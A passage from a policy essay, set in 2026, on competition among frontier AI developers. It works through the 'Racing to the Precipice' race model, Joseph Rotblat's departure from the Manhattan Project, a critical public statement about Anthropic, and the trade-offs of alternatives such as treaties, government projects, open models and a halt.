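Whether a new competitor does more harm than good depends partly on how the others respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) presents a simple model of this. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, then chooses its level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on precautions does.

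The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team chooses the precautions that serve it best given what the others choose, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

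Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to the team than losing to a rival, so it gains s·e·ε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

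s = μ/(e·n),

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a third team joins, all three choose s = 1/3, and the chance rises to 67 percent. Each team is now less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

More knowledge of rivals' progress also raises the risk, which Armstrong and his co-authors found surprising. When all teams can see each other's capability, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With two teams, the lead averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent instead of 50. With three, the lead averages 1/4 and the chance is 75 percent. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team seldom beats many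 rivals.

All the teams in the model have the same motives, so it leaves out the careful developer that the argument is about. To add one, suppose that one team always takes full precautions, whatever it loses by doing so, and that the other teams adjust to this.

| Teams in the race (μ = 1, e = 1, nobody knows any team's capability) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% |
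| Two ordinary teams and one that always takes full precautions | just under 50% |
| One ordinary team and one that always takes full precautions | 12% |

Adding a perfectly careful team to two ordinary ones barely changes the risk, because the careful team wins only about 4 percent of the time. If the careful team later behaves like the others, there are three ordinary teams and the risk is higher than if it had never entered. Making one of the two existing teams perfectly careful reduces the risk far more than adding a new one. That team wins a third of the time, and its rival can take many more precautions.

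Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company, which added a team to the race and may have made OpenAI less careful. Their defenders can reply that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek would have joined the race anyway. They can also say that a careful team should want to be at the frontier because it would win more often if its capability were much better than average.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the model fits weapons poorly in two respects. It has a single winner, but someone planning an attack can use the second-best AI system, or the fifth, which makes a crowded race more dangerous than the formula implies. On the other hand, precautions in the model only slow a team down, while real businesses will pay extra for a dependable supplier.

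*Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that loosened commitments speed up development, which then gives companies a reason to loosen them further. The model describes a similar process, in which each team that gives up on caution makes the others less cautious. Jacob Coxon described this from the inside, writing that his former colleagues see the danger clearly but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026).

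In the model, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk when two teams don't know their capabilities, because both then take full precautions. Agreements between rivals, shared safety research and mergers would all help to reduce enmity.

Its result about knowledge applies to knowledge of capability, so it may count against letting inspectors publish how fast a company is improving. METR's estimate for Anthropic could well have made rivals hurry. But an inspector can report that a filter works or that a company has kept a promise without revealing who is ahead.

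### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The fifth premise is that the builder stays careful under pressure. Anthropic can cite its refusal of the Pentagon's terms as evidence, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, credits it for that. But PauseAI also argues that no private company will hold out alone against "the pull of market competition", and cites the dropped commitment to pause as proof. Anthropic has existed for only a few years, so it helps to look at an older project whose members also built something terrible because they feared somebody worse would build it first.

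Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British scientists working on the Manhattan Project. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes Rotblat's 1985 account of why he had started work on the atomic bomb. He had persuaded himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using one only by having their own and threatening to retaliate. He never envisaged that they would use it, "not even against the Germans".

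Rotblat came to doubt that the work was justified but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In late 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before. In an interview reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, he says he then decided that his presence "was no longer justified". He resigned and returned to England. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

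The work continued without him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan, whose nuclear ambitions had never been the reason for the project. Many of the scientists had joined on the condition that the bomb was needed to counter Germany, but that condition existed only in their minds. By the time it no longer held, they admired their colleagues and had nearly solved the problem, and the government had its own uses for the bomb.

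Rotblat also had little chance of persuading anyone by leaving. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog, security officers had compiled a thick dossier that accused him of spying. His belongings vanished on the train home, and he was forbidden to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving. OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements were much milder, but they too kept people's reasons for leaving from those who most needed to hear them. Coxon could at least publish his reasons, and a public argument about them followed even though his former colleagues held millions of dollars in shares.

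The comparison is weaker in other ways. Germany had dropped out of the race, whereas Anthropic's rivals are close behind it and sometimes ahead, so the fear that justified founding Anthropic remains. Anthropic's founders control their company and could stop, while the scientists at Los Alamos worked for a government and had no say over how it used the bomb. Anthropic has also put its condition in writing, which the scientists never did. It has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

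It is hard to know when that condition would apply. A war ends on a particular day, but there will nearly always be another company that might be catching up. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had something like a clear lead in hacking ability. It restricted Mythos Preview but kept building, and it had a stronger model in use by June. This did not break a promise, since Anthropic expected rivals to catch up soon, but it is a sign of how rarely a developer will feel far enough ahead to stop.

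Better knowledge would have helped in 1944, because more of the scientists might have left or argued for a different policy if they had known earlier that Germany had given up on the bomb. This fits the race model. Knowledge generally increases the danger in that model, but a team that knows its lead is large enough takes full precautions. An inspector who could confirm that a feared rival was far behind would therefore benefit everyone.

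Some of Anthropic's sympathisers welcome the comparison with Los Alamos. Vendrov (2026), a former employee, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that nobody can understand the company without imagining the physicists after the first test, when they realised that people would have to learn to live together peacefully or die. But Rotblat had left Los Alamos more than six months before that test. The other physicists' new seriousness was sincere and did some good in later decades, but it came after they had handed over the bomb.

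Rotblat's later career is also relevant to the premise about influence. He worked against nuclear weapons from outside any weapons programme and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, which brings scientists together to reduce the danger from those weapons. His work had taken half a century by then, which is a drawback for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

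On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build ...". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

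The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard. Soares also signed, as did Mikhail Samin, the critic of Anthropic's governance. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors were not deterred, at least at first, and the share sale raised more than $81 billion.

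Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face are among the signatories who compete with Anthropic or would gain from looser rules on open models. Most signatories have no such interest. But a Fields Medal gives its holder no special insight into a company's conduct, so the case depends more on the charges than on who signed.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, sets out the organisers' three charges:

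- **Self-improvement.** Anthropic warns about AI that builds better AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This is hard to deny, and Mowshowitz read the prospectus in much the same way. But Anthropic also postponed its next model in November, which a company that cared only about being first would not have done.
- **The pause.** Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments in February. It did, but "quietly" is unfair to a change that the company announced and defended at length.
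- **Lobbying.** Anthropic worked to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei has since conceded that its draft bill overrode state law too broadly. In a defence that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino said that some of the company's stricter ideas, such as those on pacing development, were too new to have been turned into legislative language.

Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when Coxon said the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "always been transparent" about the benefits and the risks, and pointed to its cybersecurity and biology tests and its scaling policy. This is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic hides the danger, but the signatories complain that it describes the danger and carries on anyway. Anthropic could also have some of the best safeguards in the industry and still be unsafe.

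Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was more candid in his response to Coxon. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he said the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to make future AI behave as intended. He considered today's models low risk. His response supports the company's account of its motives but undermines any assurance that good motives will be enough.

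Another defender, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". 404 Media reports that David Sacks mocked the endorsement and accused Anthropic of trying to bring in AI regulation through Democratic states. The signatories make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbies for too little regulation. Both complaints can be true, since a company can support a state transparency law one year and a federal bill that weakens state law the next.

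The MisAnthropic Statement does not mention weapons. A reader could accept all three of its charges and still think that Anthropic will keep blocking questions about pathogens. The charges matter because they are evidence about whether the company keeps its promises when doing so is against its interests. The signatories also don't propose anyone more reliable. They include both Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and the leaders of PauseAI, who would be unlikely to agree with him on an alternative.

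### Whom to rely on instead

A developer with serious faults may still be better than every available alternative, including those with attractive names. The same three questions apply to the developer and to each alternative.

| Alternative | Is it able to restrict weapons capabilities? | Does it want to? | Would it under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less cautious company | Mostly, with the same techniques and less practice | Enough to avoid a scandal | Only while a failure would be traceable |
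| A government project | Yes against outsiders, if its secrets don't leak | Yes against outsiders; much less for its own forces | Probably not in a war |
| Openly released models | Only before release | Depends on the developer | After release, nobody can restrict anything |
| An international body or treaty | Only if it can inspect chips and data centres | Members want limits on one another | A member may cheat or leave |
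| A halt | Yes for new abilities; no for models people already have | Only if the main governments agree | Less and less as the gain from cheating grows |

A less cautious company is the most likely substitute because such companies already exist. Customers can still influence them. PauseAI reports that a petition to boycott ChatGPT gathered more than 2.5 million signatures when OpenAI took on classified work after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI then added its clause on domestic surveillance. But this pressure depends on disclosure, because customers would not have known to object if the contract had stayed secret.

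A government project would not have to sell its models, so it would have no commercial reason to release them early. It could keep a dangerous model at a few guarded sites, although the Manhattan Project failed to keep its designs from Soviet spies. Voters also have little control over a programme they don't know exists. Even Harry Truman, who was vice-president, learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president. A developer's restrictions on military use are meant to limit what its government customer does, so a government project would mostly remove them.

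Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies jointly train the largest models at secure sites. He argues that this partnership could be more legitimate, and less prone to misuse, than a project run by one state or by a technology company. It would at least give several governments a chance to object before one of them dropped a limit, though they would be less likely to object in a war they were all fighting.

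Mistral makes the best case for openly released models. It told Axios that when a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, open models are "the check on that concentration of power". The suspension of Fable 5 made this worry concrete. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in that way, even from a person growing a pathogen. Openness is most beneficial for ordinary models and most dangerous for the few that give real uplift, so a sensible rule would apply only to those few. Open models also shift power without necessarily spreading it widely, because Chinese developers currently dominate the category, as Axios notes.

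Belfield also offers the most detailed plan for a treaty. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country properly regulates its largest training projects. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. Only a few companies can afford such projects, and the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each nuclear-related item under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run would answer late, and the inspectors would learn nothing else about the work.

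The plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring huge numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or scattered data centres made large sites unnecessary. Moonshot has already come close to the leading American developers despite US limits on selling chips to China. Treaties without inspection can also fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The nuclear regime also took decades to build, while a developer's promises, though imperfect, apply today.

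A halt would do the most to prevent new abilities, but it would need the same inspections as a treaty, because otherwise the first country to cheat would gain the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro would also remain on thousands of computers. Defenders would stop getting better tools for finding software flaws, though they have plenty of known flaws left to repair. The longer a halt lasted, the more tempted countries would be to break it, since each improvement in chips would make a secret project cheaper and easier to hide. A pause of a year or two, with an agreed list of safeguards to finish by its end, would be easier to keep than an open-ended ban.

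PauseAI concludes that neither companies nor governments can be trusted "as sole stewards of this technology", and wants national regulation now and a global treaty in the long run. Much of the public seems to share this distrust. Amodei himself said in August, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduces, that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry. One can accept PauseAI's conclusion without accepting its claim that voluntary commitments are worthless, because a commitment that works most of the time is still useful if someone else can step in when it fails.

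The invented developer's restriction survives a hard test 73 percent of the time. If a second body noticed and stopped half of the failures, the restriction would hold about 86 percent of the time (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5). Two such bodies, failing independently, would raise that to about 93 percent. These gains depend on the developer and the other bodies failing for different reasons. An inspector who answers to the ministry demanding an unrestricted model adds almost nothing, because the pressure that makes the company give in will also work on the inspector.
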